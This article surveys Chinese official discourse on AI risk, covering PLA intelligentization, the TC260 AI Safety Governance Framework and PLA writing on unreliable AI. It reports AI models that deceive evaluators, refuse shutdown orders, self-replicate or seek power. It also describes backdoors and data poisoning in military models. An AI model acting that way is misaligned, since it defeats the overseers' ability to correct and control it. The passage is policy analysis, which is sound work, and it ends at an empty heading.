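# Chinese official discourse on AI risk, military AI adoption and generative AI regulation

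## Who speaks for the Chinese state and military on AI

Chinese official discourse on artificial intelligence (AI) comprises the speeches, laws, diplomatic papers, press statements and military writings in which the Communist Party, the government and the armed forces state their goals for the technology and their concerns about it. Since 2017, the Party leadership has told the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Over roughly the same period, diplomats and defense spokespersons have warned other countries that military AI could escape human control. Civilian regulators have placed binding rules on companies that offer AI services to the public. The most important of these are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023.

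Generative AI means models that produce text, images, audio, video or other content. The best-known type is the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Engineers train such a model on a very large body of text by having it predict the next fragment of a passage, then adjusting its internal numerical settings to make the correct fragment more likely. To write, the trained model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in this process checks the result against the facts, so fluent output can be false. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed a year of articles in China's military press and found some that describe ChatGPT as a next-word predictor, prone to random answers on military matters outside its training data.

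### The institutions

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs. The CMC commands the PLA and issues military regulations. In January 2026, the Ministry of National Defense announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a CMC vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) lists only two remaining CMC members as of that August: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector.

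The Ministry of National Defense holds press conferences and deals with foreign militaries, but it does not command troops. At Beijing's Xiangshan Forum on 16 September 2026, its minister, Dong Jun, asked other countries to strengthen risk assessment and rule-making for AI (The Straits Times, *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*). He had no seat on the commission that Lim had described a month earlier.

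The PLA also runs its own universities and research academies. Of these, the Academy of Military Science is the most concerned with doctrine, and the PLA has directed it to combine new technologies with new ways of fighting. On the civilian side, the Foreign Ministry speaks to the United Nations and the foreign press, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads regulation of online content and generative AI services.

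### What each kind of text can commit the state to

A Chinese official text is roughly as authoritative as the body that approved it. The list below runs from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of text | What it can commit the state to | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and Party documents | The direction of policy for Party, government and military alike | Create detailed duties that a court or inspector could enforce |
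| Laws and regulations | Duties and penalties for the people and bodies within their scope | Reach anyone outside that scope |
| Official position papers | A stance that other governments can quote back to Beijing | Change practice at home without a law or an order |
| Spokespersons' statements | Approved wording on the question of the day | Settle a policy that no higher text contains |
| *PLA Daily* commentary | The line that the CMC wants the troops to hear | Give orders |
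| Signed theory articles | Very little: editors found the argument fit to print | Show that the CMC agrees with it |
| Academic journal papers | Nothing; they record debate among specialists | Speak for any institution |

The table mixes legal and political authority. Only laws and regulations create enforceable duties, but a Party congress report ranks above them because officials draft laws to serve the direction the Party has set. Sources lower in the table give more detail. Xi's 2017 instruction on military AI is nine Chinese characters long, while Takagi had about 370 theory articles to read from 2023 alone. Anyone who wants to know how the PLA might use a language model, or what could go wrong with it, has to rely mostly on non-binding texts.

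Spokespersons' statements need particularly careful reading because they answer whatever reporters ask. On 14 September 2026, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry about American calls to slow AI development. Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, had also described Chinese AI as a threat to US security. Guo warned against "spreading threat narratives", according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. A day later, when asked about AI experts' fears about the technology, he urged safeguards to keep it from "getting out of control", according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). The two answers are compatible, but each on its own would give a reader a quite different idea of how seriously Beijing takes the danger.

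Position papers change more slowly than answers to press questions, and diplomats build on them for years. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), for example, is the English version of a formal submission to the United Nations on military AI. Ambassadors' speeches fall between the two. In a June 2026 address, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, described the military use of AI as an irreversible trend (Fudan University, 2026).

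Articles in the military press carry different levels of authority. *PLA Daily* (*Jiefangjun Bao*) is the official newspaper of the CMC, and its editorials and pieces by "this paper's commentator" express the newspaper's own position. The Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* does something similar with pen names, such as "Wen Ping", the byline on *让技术永远成为人的工具* (Wen, 2026), a commentary on keeping technology a human tool. Signed theory articles are less closely tied to the institution. *PLA Daily* typically prints four of them every Tuesday and Thursday, and they often explore a problem without settling it. A typical example from *PLA Daily*, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), grants that AI makes the battlefield more transparent but argues that uncertainty has only moved, in a less visible form, into every link of the chain of command.

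### Intelligentization

That article's title contains the central term of Chinese military writing on AI, intelligentization (*zhinenghua*, 智能化), which means building AI and related technologies into the armed forces. Official doctrine treats it as the last of three stages. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, gives brief definitions of all three:

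- Mechanization is the fielding of modern platforms and equipment.
- Informatization links that equipment to networks such as GPS.
- Intelligentization integrates AI, quantum computing, big data and other emerging technologies into the joint force.

A modern howitzer, for instance, is part of mechanization, and a data link that sends it target coordinates is part of informatization. Software that finds the target in drone footage and proposes which howitzer should fire would count as intelligentization. The stages overlap in practice, and in 2020 the Party leadership set the goal of developing all three together by 2027.

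The term "intelligentization" has no precise definition. Bresnick (2024) observes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and that definitions remain purposefully vague. Takagi takes the word to mean the use of weapons systems based on AI, which is narrower than Stokes's list. Two analysts can therefore correctly count "articles on intelligentization" in the same newspaper and get different totals.

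They also disagree about when the term entered the Party's vocabulary. Takagi writes that Xi used it three times at the 20th Party Congress in October 2022 and that the concept did not come up at the 19th Congress in 2017. Bresnick writes that Xi urged the PLA in his 2017 speech to speed up intelligentization. Bresnick is right. Xinhua's bilingual text of the speech, *党的十九大报告(双语全文)* (2017), contains the phrase 加快军事智能化发展, "speed up the development of military intelligentization", which the official English translates as "speed up development of intelligent military". The word "intelligentization" does not appear in the English, which may explain Takagi's error, though he does not say which version he used. The official English also translates the Chinese for informatization as "IT application", so English readers do not see the names of two of the three stages.

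The term had therefore reached the highest rank of Party text by October 2017. A Taiwanese study, *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, likewise starts from the 2017 report, then turns to the 2019 defense white paper, whose drafters saw the first signs of intelligentized war. Xi gave his instruction five years before the release of ChatGPT, so the policy cannot have begun as a response to chatbots, and language models were a later addition to the program. The term is still in use. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), on the course of military intelligentization, opens with Engels's remark that military technology forces changes in the way armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

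### What authorized writing is evidence of

Every article in *PLA Daily* requires institutional approval. Lim, who searched eight years of the newspaper for what its writers say about commanders and AI, concludes that the articles can show which positions the institution has repeatedly authorized and declined to revise, but not what individual officers privately believe. Lim calls this evidence of commitment, as distinct from sincerity.

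His rule works well for a theme that recurs year after year, but much less well for a single article. In the theory pages of 2023, Takagi found both a forecast that AI would come to dominate battlefield decisions and an assurance that humans would remain the supreme rulers of the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Editors approved both, so a single article shows only that a view is permitted. The case for calling a view an official line is stronger when the same wording keeps recurring, and stronger still when it appears in a higher-ranked source, such as a spokesperson's statement or a position paper.

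Self-censorship narrows that range before any editor sees a draft. Bresnick worked from Chinese journal papers, and PLA affiliates wrote about a third of the 59 he studied most closely. He notes that openly criticizing the PLA can have professional consequences, so he treated recommendations as indirect admissions. For example, an author who urges China to develop better sensors probably thinks the present ones fall short. This inference is reasonable but loose, because authors also recommend things out of habit. Bresnick adds that censors may remove whole publications, which would skew any collection of articles. But the papers address other Chinese specialists, and he thinks their authors are unlikely to deliberately mislead that audience.

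Self-censorship probably affects specific criticism more than general criticism. Guo's statement of 15 September 2026 included the standard promise to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", so an officer who writes that AI can be unreliable is repeating official language and risks little. Naming a failing PLA program is much riskier. General warnings are therefore likely to be common in print and specific ones rare, whatever the state of the equipment. Lim acknowledges that silence is also weak evidence.

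Secrecy makes it hard to compare any of this with practice. Stokes found little open information on which AI systems the PLA had fielded, and points out that software, unlike a new aircraft, does not show up in satellite images. Bresnick cautions that even authors inside the PLA may not know of the latest developments or may lack permission to discuss them. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that it was still unclear which AI models the PLA uses.

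English-language readers also rely on translation. American experts and Chinese counterparts convened by Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI in national security since 2019, during which they saw a need for parallel glossaries, one from each side. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* came out in 2024 and was expanded as recently as January 2026. AI now does some of the translating. Claude, Anthropic's language model, translated Wen's *Qiushi* commentary into English, with human editing by the newsletter Sinocism.

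### The same warning in a theory article and a press statement

When Chinese writers and officials discuss AI risk, they often say in nearly the same terms that a machine must not take over decisions for which a human has to answer. PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), on how skill in command can meet the challenge of algorithms, credits algorithms with fast calculation, pattern recognition and the processing of huge amounts of information, but reserves value judgments and "ultimate responsibility" for humans. Defense Ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin said on 11 March 2026 that letting algorithms hold the power of life and death erodes ethical restraint and accountability in war and could lead to a loss of control over the technology. He mentioned the film *The Terminator*, so he evidently meant a broader loss of control than a drone malfunctioning.

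The theory article is about educating Chinese officers. Its publication shows that the CMC's newspaper accepts the argument, and Lim gives evidence that the core claim is repeated, so it is fair to treat that claim as an institutional line. However, the article does not require any unit to keep an officer in the firing sequence.

Jiang's words have a higher rank and were aimed at American conduct. According to China Daily (2026), he was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted military use of companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI tools extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Foreign governments can quote his answer as an official statement, but it contains no information about what the PLA does. The idea also appears in a position paper China submitted to the UN in 2025. In its Chinese text, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*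 calls on all states to treat humans as ultimately responsible and to ensure that humans control the relevant weapon systems. That includes China, though the paper is a diplomatic statement and not domestic law.

The March 2026 statement also differs between English and Chinese. In English, Jiang says that "human primacy must be upheld" and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. The Chinese, in the bilingual version carried by Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, has the first clause, with a verb closer to "should" than "must", but omits the second, so the promise on weapon systems appears only in the English translation. That promise still reflects China's general position, since an earlier spokesperson, Wu Qian, had used the missing words in Chinese. China's Ministry of National Defense, in *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023), quotes him on ensuring that such weapon systems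 stay under human control forever.

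## What civilian state documents count as an AI risk

China's civilian leaders and planners usually discuss the risks of AI together with its benefits, under the formula "development and security". The formula predates the current AI boom. When Xi introduced his "overall national security" concept in April 2014, he told officials to attend to both goals, because development was the foundation of security and security the condition for development. The Interim Measures applied the formula to generative AI in 2023.

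Taken literally, the formula doesn't rank the two goals, so it doesn't settle conflicts between them. An official can cite it to support a subsidy or a ban. The surrounding text is often a better guide to priorities.

Technical documents usually use the phrase "equal emphasis" (并重). The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) catalogs AI risks and remedies. It was issued by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC. Its first principle includes equal emphasis on development and security, its second prioritizes innovative development, and its third makes risk prevention "the starting point and ultimate goal".

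Planning documents put more emphasis on growth. The 2024 guide to AI standards, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）*, pairs "high-quality development" with "high-level security", but its stated goal is to seize an early lead in the AI industry. Even Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in a September 2026 article that China should use high-level security and effective governance to advance the healthy and orderly development of AI, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*.

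Senior officials also describe security as a "bottom line", meaning a minimum that development must not breach. Chen urged China to seize the lead in AI while holding that line, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026). Two days later, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry used the same image, along with the phrase "equal emphasis", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Such a minimum is compatible with very fast growth, and how much it constrains development depends on where officials draw the line and which dangers they have in mind.

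### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (freedom from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). TC260's official English text alternates between the two, with "safety" in the title and "security" in the formula. Its heading on "social security risks" refers to the security of society, not to pensions. At least six senses of the word matter for AI, and version 1.0 of the framework has entries for all of them.

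| Sense of *anquan* | What goes wrong | Entries in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Content security | A model produces material that Chinese law forbids, political content above all | Information and content safety |
| Data security | Personal data or business secrets leak, or someone collects them without consent | Data leakage; illegal collection and use |
| System reliability | A model invents facts or fails in unfamiliar conditions | Unreliable output; robustness |
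| Social stability | AI unsettles employment, family life or education | Challenges to the traditional social order |
| National security | Foreign states cut off chips or use AI to influence the public | Supply chain security; cognitive warfare |
| Loss of control by advanced systems | An AI system gathers resources, copies itself and resists human direction | AI becoming uncontrollable in the future |

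Unreliability and breaches of content security overlap, but they call for different remedies. A chatbot that invents a political scandal is unreliable and also breaches content security. Better accuracy would solve only the first problem, since a censor might object to the story even if it were true.

Chinese specialists draw some of these distinctions. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, separates AI *anquan* from traditional cybersecurity and data security in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). It argues that AI risks take more varied forms, are harder to test for and are poorly suited to existing management methods. The institute's earlier *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) cites a list from Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative that treats safety (*anquan*), reliability, controllability and fairness as separate qualities. *Anquan* has a narrow meaning in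 that list, though in the phrase "development and security" it can mean anything in the table.

"Controllable" is also ambiguous. On 25 April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's leading group of about two dozen officials, that China must ensure AI is safe, reliable and controllable. In the same speech he called for an "autonomously controllable" base of software and hardware, according to Xinhua's translated summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The second phrase directly follows a reference to high-end microchips and means technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off, so a model could run on "autonomously controllable" chips and still not be controllable in the first sense.

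The opposite term, loss of control (*shikong*), has no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The paper distinguishes two dimensions. In one, a person or machine stops working according to set rules or human wishes. In the other, humans lose the ability to operate and manage it. A trading program with a bug fits the first even if its owner can still switch it off, and it fits the second once nobody can. TC260 used both dimensions in 2024. It wrote of "loss of control" in cars and medical systems after misuse or an outside attack, and a separate entry described AI that tries to seize control from humans.

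### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The framework sorts 26 risks into two groups of thirteen. "Inherent" risks come from the technology itself and cover models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. Application risks arise from the use of AI and are divided into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. For example, a model's tendency to present false statements as fact is an inherent risk, while a criminal's use of a working model to write phishing emails is an application risk.

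Some of the sorting is political. Interruptions in the supply of chips and software are classed as inherent risks, although the entry blames them on "unilateral coercive measures" by certain countries, which don't arise from the technology itself. The prospect of AI seizing control from humans is the last of the 26 risks and is classed as ethical. The only technical countermeasure listed for it in the table of risks and remedies is emergency management and control for AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. Such measures would help a power company through an outage but would do little against a system that had copied itself onto computers elsewhere. The advice that users in key sectors keep AI under human authorization and be able to switch quickly to manual methods addresses the risk more directly.

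Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, the drafters were responding to unexpectedly fast progress, especially in reasoning models and in small, capable open-source models. They added a third class, derivative risks, for the effects of AI on society. These include falling demand for labor, heavy use of electricity, land and water, and emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says version 1.0 also had this class, but the 2024 text has only two classes.

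The loss-of-control scenario changed little between the 2024 and 2025 texts. The 2024 text already described AI that acquires outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. The 2025 text, as Jiang quotes it, repeats that sequence and adds that it could be triggered by a sudden "leap" in intelligence, which the drafters say they cannot rule out.

The proposed responses changed more. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a new appendix on trustworthy AI. Its first item is a system of human control at critical stages, so that people make the final decision. The drafters also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

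The treatment of weapons knowledge developed in a similar way. Version 1.0 already covered AI that makes it easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 adds that broad training data may include basic weapons knowledge, and that retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while composing an answer, can supply more. It calls this a loss of control over knowledge and capabilities, yet another use of "loss of control", this time for the escape of information. Sheehan and Singer list excluding sensitive weapons data from training among the countermeasures, but version 1.0 already contains that measure in almost the same words.

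The discussion of open-source models was a larger addition. Developers of these models publish the weights, a model's internal numerical settings, so that anyone can download and modify it. The drafters warned that flaws in one such model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious versions. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative discussion of the subject in a Chinese government document, but find the proposed remedy, better assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying. Version 2.0 also has a scheme for grading risks by a system's level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its use.

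Neither version creates a legal duty. The CAC's notice describes version 2.0 as a "technical document" of the committee, in Geopolitechs' translation, so Jiang goes too far in writing that its appendix "mandates" ultimate human control. The framework's influence comes from how officials use it afterward. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 circulated a draft plan for the technical standards needed to apply it. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help write a formal standard on risk grading.

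### Leaders and planners on AI risk

The Politburo session of April 2025 was its first on AI since October 2018. Xi spent most of his speech on how China could win superiority in the field through basic research, chips, data, computing power, financial support and education. The official summary devotes one paragraph to risk and names no specific hazard. China Daily's English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), describes AI as bringing both unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges". Xi called for faster work on laws, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines, and for "systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response".

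The government's revised national emergency plan, published in February 2025, already included AI safety in official disaster preparation. Xi's later request for early warning and emergency response therefore extended existing work.

Xi's list of legal tools stayed in use longer. In its October 2025 recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 Five-Year Plan, the Party called for strengthening AI governance by improving laws and regulations, policy systems, application norms and ethical guidelines, the same items in the same order as Xi's list. In the same passage, it urged China to seize the commanding heights of AI applications in industry. A separate passage on national security lists AI, data, biology and space among the emerging fields in which the state should build up its capacity. Guo repeated Xi's list in September 2026. Its repetition across ranks makes it firmly official language, but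 it describes instruments of government without specifying which dangers they should address.

Xi was more specific on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) lists innovation and openness as his first point and risk as his second. Under risk, he stressed that AI must always remain under human control and urged other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a criticism of foreign technology controls. TC260's 2024 list of inherent risks had similarly combined concern about the technology itself with a complaint about export restrictions.

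TC260 took up Xi's language within two months. On 14 September 2026 it released version 3.0 of the framework, whose guiding principle is to strengthen risk awareness and ensure that AI is safe and controllable, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This wording closely matches the heading of Xi's second point. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that the new version still gives development and security "equal weight" and puts more stress on matching controls to the level of risk.

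A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, describes the document in more detail. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and robots now have their own entries among the application risks. The drafters recommend giving each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for high-risk operations, and withdrawing the agent's credentials when it goes out of service. They also discuss cases in which models deceived their evaluators or refused orders to shut down. The corresponding entry in version 1.0 was a prediction. The supply-chain entry remains among the inherent risks.

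Chen's article appeared the day before version 3.0, in the CAC's magazine *China Cyberspace*. He set out six risks:

- damage to political security
- more powerful cyberattacks
- espionage and leaks of secrets
- foreign monopolies and technology controls
- strain on social governance
- a transformation of warfare

In HK01's and etnet's reports of Chen's list, none of the six risks is an AI system escaping human control on its own. Under the fifth heading, Chen does mention opaque algorithms and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions. But most of his examples involve people misusing AI: hostile forces spread rumors, foreign states restrict technology, and careless Chinese users type sensitive data into foreign chatbots.

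### Whether extreme risk has become a priority

Chinese scholars who explained version 2.0 to the public saw a change of direction. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called it a "major leap" from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, with humanity's long-term survival among the things to protect. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Both men were presenting the document favorably, and much of what they praised was already in the 2024 text, but the CAC chose to publish Wang's reading on its own website.

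Xi's statement of July 2026 is stronger evidence, because it comes from China's top leader and explicitly mentions human control. Talk of extreme risk would be weaker evidence if officials had written it mainly for foreigners, since diplomatic language commits them to little. Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was primarily a domestic document, because TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, and because version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. Version 3.0 came out at the same annual event, but the Foreign Ministry cited it to reporters the next day, so it now serves both domestic and foreign audiences.

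The opposing evidence comes mainly from what the state enforces. The main motive for China's binding AI rules has been control of politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer expect that to continue. They judged in October 2025 that Beijing gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Chen's article supports them on political security. Bloomberg's report, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026), describes him as seeing AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. But Chen heads the agency responsible for counterespionage, and a list of risks from the science ministry would probably look different.

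Even on political stability, the leadership seems to see benefits in AI as well as risks. In November 2025, Xi led another Politburo session, this time on governing the internet. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025), concluded that he appears to see AI more as an aid to the Party's control of the Chinese internet than as a threat to it.

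Concern for political stability need not compete with concern about extreme risk. An AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control, as Sheehan and Singer point out, so a leadership preoccupied with its own authority has reason to fear both. Economic growth is harder to reconcile with these concerns. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 session noted that, after ChatGPT, the government had concentrated on market reform and wider access to computing power and data instead of backing a few developers of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). That approach makes the most extreme systems less central to policy, but it also gives officials a strong interest in rapid adoption everywhere else.

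On balance, the documents show that extreme risk has received more attention since 2024, with more technical detail and mentions by higher-ranking people. They do not show that it now takes priority over economic growth. The clearest sign of that would be a binding rule requiring a company to withhold a profitable model that failed a loss-of-control test, but a TC260 framework cannot impose such a rule. Testing is also incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology center, told state media in September 2026 that China still urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails.

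## Unreliable AI systems in Chinese military writing

An unreliable AI system fails, makes errors or is fooled by an enemy while still under its operators' control. For example, a drone sent to destroy a radar might waste a missile on a wooden decoy because its image-recognition software cannot tell the decoy from the radar. Its operators can still call the drone back. If it stopped responding to them, the problem would be loss of control. The word *shikong* can refer to either problem.

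Chinese military authors have practical reasons to write about unreliable AI. Those Bresnick studied worried that untrustworthy systems would hit civilians or friendly troops, and that soldiers who distrusted a system would use it badly or not at all. An officer can therefore strongly support military AI and still publish a long list of its faults.

### Three studies of the texts

Most of what English-language readers know about that list comes from three studies. Bresnick searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 2020 to 2022 in a large Chinese academic database for AI terms paired with military ones. He read 130 relevant articles in full and recorded the concerns, difficulties and recommendations in the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in publications run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies.

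His search terms may have biased the sample toward papers about danger. Apart from "weapon", the military terms were "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", and papers on those subjects are likely to focus on what could go wrong. His appendix also gives the Chinese word for deterrence as the translation of "nuclear weapons". Either this is a misprint or the search missed papers that used only the Chinese term for nuclear weapons. He deliberately excluded problems with personnel and operational concepts.

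Takagi avoided the problem of search terms by reading every theory article that PLA Daily published in 2023. There were about 370, of which 132 dealt with military AI. His sample is complete, but it covers only one newspaper in one year. He concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware of the dangers and limitations of AI", but signed theory articles can't prove that about the institution.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organization RAND, is the most recent of the three. It reviews more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, including news and commentary. Its appendix lists 16 journals, some published by PLA-affiliated organizations and the rest AI or defense-industry journals in which PLA researchers often publish. RAND's summary describes these 16 sources less exactly,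 as academic journals and newspapers related to the PLA. Where the full text of a journal article was not online, the researchers used an abstract or summary.

Wang and colleagues found their journals by "snowballing", adding titles as they went. They consider the sample representative because its research topics match the PLA's stated goal of faster kill chains (the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result). This argument is partly circular, since a sample that missed other kinds of research would match that goal just as well.

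None of the three studies counted how often each fault came up, so they show which faults Chinese authors have raised in print but not which are most common in that writing. Their findings also differ on escalation, which worried most of the authors in Bresnick's sample but received little attention in the later RAND sample.

### Too little data from real war

A program that recognizes tanks learns from thousands of images that people have labeled "tank" or "not a tank". It searches for patterns that separate the two groups and applies them to new images. If the battlefield looks different from the training images, the patterns may no longer work.

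China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data. The writers Bresnick cites add that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, while simulations take time and money. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. Reconnaissance and intercepted communications produce a great deal of material, but it arrives unlabeled and mixes true information with enemy deception, according to PLA Daily, which Takagi cites. Labeling this material is difficult because even an expert may be unable to tell what a blurred image from a battle shows.

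The data shortage is worse in some environments than in others. Wang and colleagues cite research on complex air combat and on underwater operations, where sensors are limited and few datasets exist. Military text for training language models is also scarce. In *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2024) explain that military documents are highly classified, come in inconsistent formats and sit on separate networks, and that only specialists can label them. They also complain that civilian models do not understand military language. They work at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force outside the PLA.

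Chinese authors propose several ways around the shortage:

- **More collection.** Units record more of their activity and follow common measurement standards.
- **Synthetic data.** Simulators generate artificial examples to supplement the real ones.
- **Transfer learning.** Engineers start with a model trained on a similar task for which data is plentiful, then adjust it with a small military dataset.
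- **Human knowledge.** Experts write down facts and the links between them in a form that software can use, so that the system has less to learn from examples.
- **Commercial help.** Companies that specialize in data processing clean and organize military data.

The first of these is slow, and the second and third depend on guesses about the next war. A simulator can generate a million air battles, but none will contain a tactic its programmers did not think of. Some of the writers Bresnick studied doubted that any amount of data could give a weapon the equivalent of combat experience.

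None of these measures helps much if people falsify the data. Lim's keyword study of PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, found that the newspaper often discusses distorted, incomplete or falsified data but hardly ever connects the problem with the purges of senior officers. Lim does connect them, arguing that officers who fear punishment may overstate their units' readiness, and that an AI system fed with those reports would make false figures look like a machine-verified assessment. He infers this from the officers' incentives, but it is plausible, and better algorithms would not change those incentives.

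### Deception, data poisoning and backdoors

Enemies can also corrupt the data an AI system receives. The Chinese writers in Bresnick's study feared that camouflage and false electro-optical targets would fool Chinese sensors. They also discussed adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. By 2024, according to Wang and colleagues, Chinese writers also feared fake signals, maps and videos made to mislead the PLA's AI. Two writers they cite concluded that AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it.

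Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. If an enemy secretly adds images of its missile launchers to a training set with the label "civilian truck", the model learns to ignore launchers, and the enemy doesn't have to break into the finished weapon. The writers in Bresnick's sample saw a dilemma, because an army that collects more data to make its systems accurate also has more data to protect.

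A backdoor is a hidden way into a system or a hidden behavior that a particular signal sets off. It is hard to find by testing because the system works normally until the signal comes. This is a concrete concern for Chinese military language models. Gao and colleagues report that Tianji, a defense model from the Chinese company Yuanting, is built on several existing models, including LLaMA, from the American company Meta. They argue that the military should choose base models it can control and run offline, though they do not claim that LLaMA contains a backdoor.

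Other proposed defenses come from ordinary computer security. Under a zero-trust design, every user and device must prove its identity before each request, even inside the network. Blockchain, a shared record that makes later changes visible, could protect data from tampering, but it would not show whether the data was true when entered. Wang and colleagues also found a method from the PLA Army Research Institute for rating how vulnerable different AI systems are, and research on detecting malicious code.

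Gao and colleagues favor keeping models on physically isolated networks, which reduces leaks and makes remote attacks harder, but they acknowledge that isolation can hurt a model's performance. Isolation also would not protect against a backdoor that was already in a model when engineers copied it onto the network.

### Opaque reasoning

A neural network reaches its answer through a very large number of calculations, none of which corresponds to a reason that a person could check. This "black box" problem is prominent in the papers from 2020 to 2022, and some of the writers Bresnick reviewed called it one of the main bottlenecks in AI development. A commander who cannot see why a system recommends an attack has trouble telling a sound recommendation from a lucky guess, and engineers have trouble predicting when the system will fail. One writer warned against using poorly explainable algorithms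 in nuclear command or early warning.

Gao and colleagues propose an architecture in which a large model directs several small ones. The large model reads an order, breaks it into tasks and sends each task, such as planning a route, to a small model trained for it. Engineers can test the small models separately, and an officer can see which one produced each part of the plan. Gao and colleagues expect this to make the whole system easier to explain. It probably would, but the large model's initial interpretation of the order would be as opaque as before.

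### Hallucination and "information cocoons"

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Hallucinations are more likely where training data is limited, as it often is on military subjects. In PLA Daily articles from 2023, Takagi also found complaints that ChatGPT cannot recognize its own errors or update its knowledge in real time. By March 2025, the newspaper was using the term "AI hallucinations". Wang and colleagues cite an article whose title urges readers to guard against them.

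Gao and colleagues recommend the two main remedies, better training text and retrieval from documents. Retrieval lets an officer compare an answer with its source, but the answer will be wrong if the source is out of date or was planted by an enemy.

Some of these errors are hard to catch because they are unlike human ones. Colleagues know to check whether a tired staff officer has put a regiment on the wrong side of a river, but they might not think to check whether a language model has invented the regiment. Wang and colleagues cite Chinese scholars who worry that users will overlook such mistakes because they are hard to anticipate.

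In an "information cocoon", a user sees only the information that an algorithm has selected and so misses other sources and explanations. For instance, if an intelligence officer spent a week reading about tanks, the software might start ranking reports about tanks higher and reports about ships lower. The officer could then miss a landing force, even if every report was accurate. Fact-checking does not help with this problem, because the officer never sees the missing reports.

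### Officers who trust AI too little or too much

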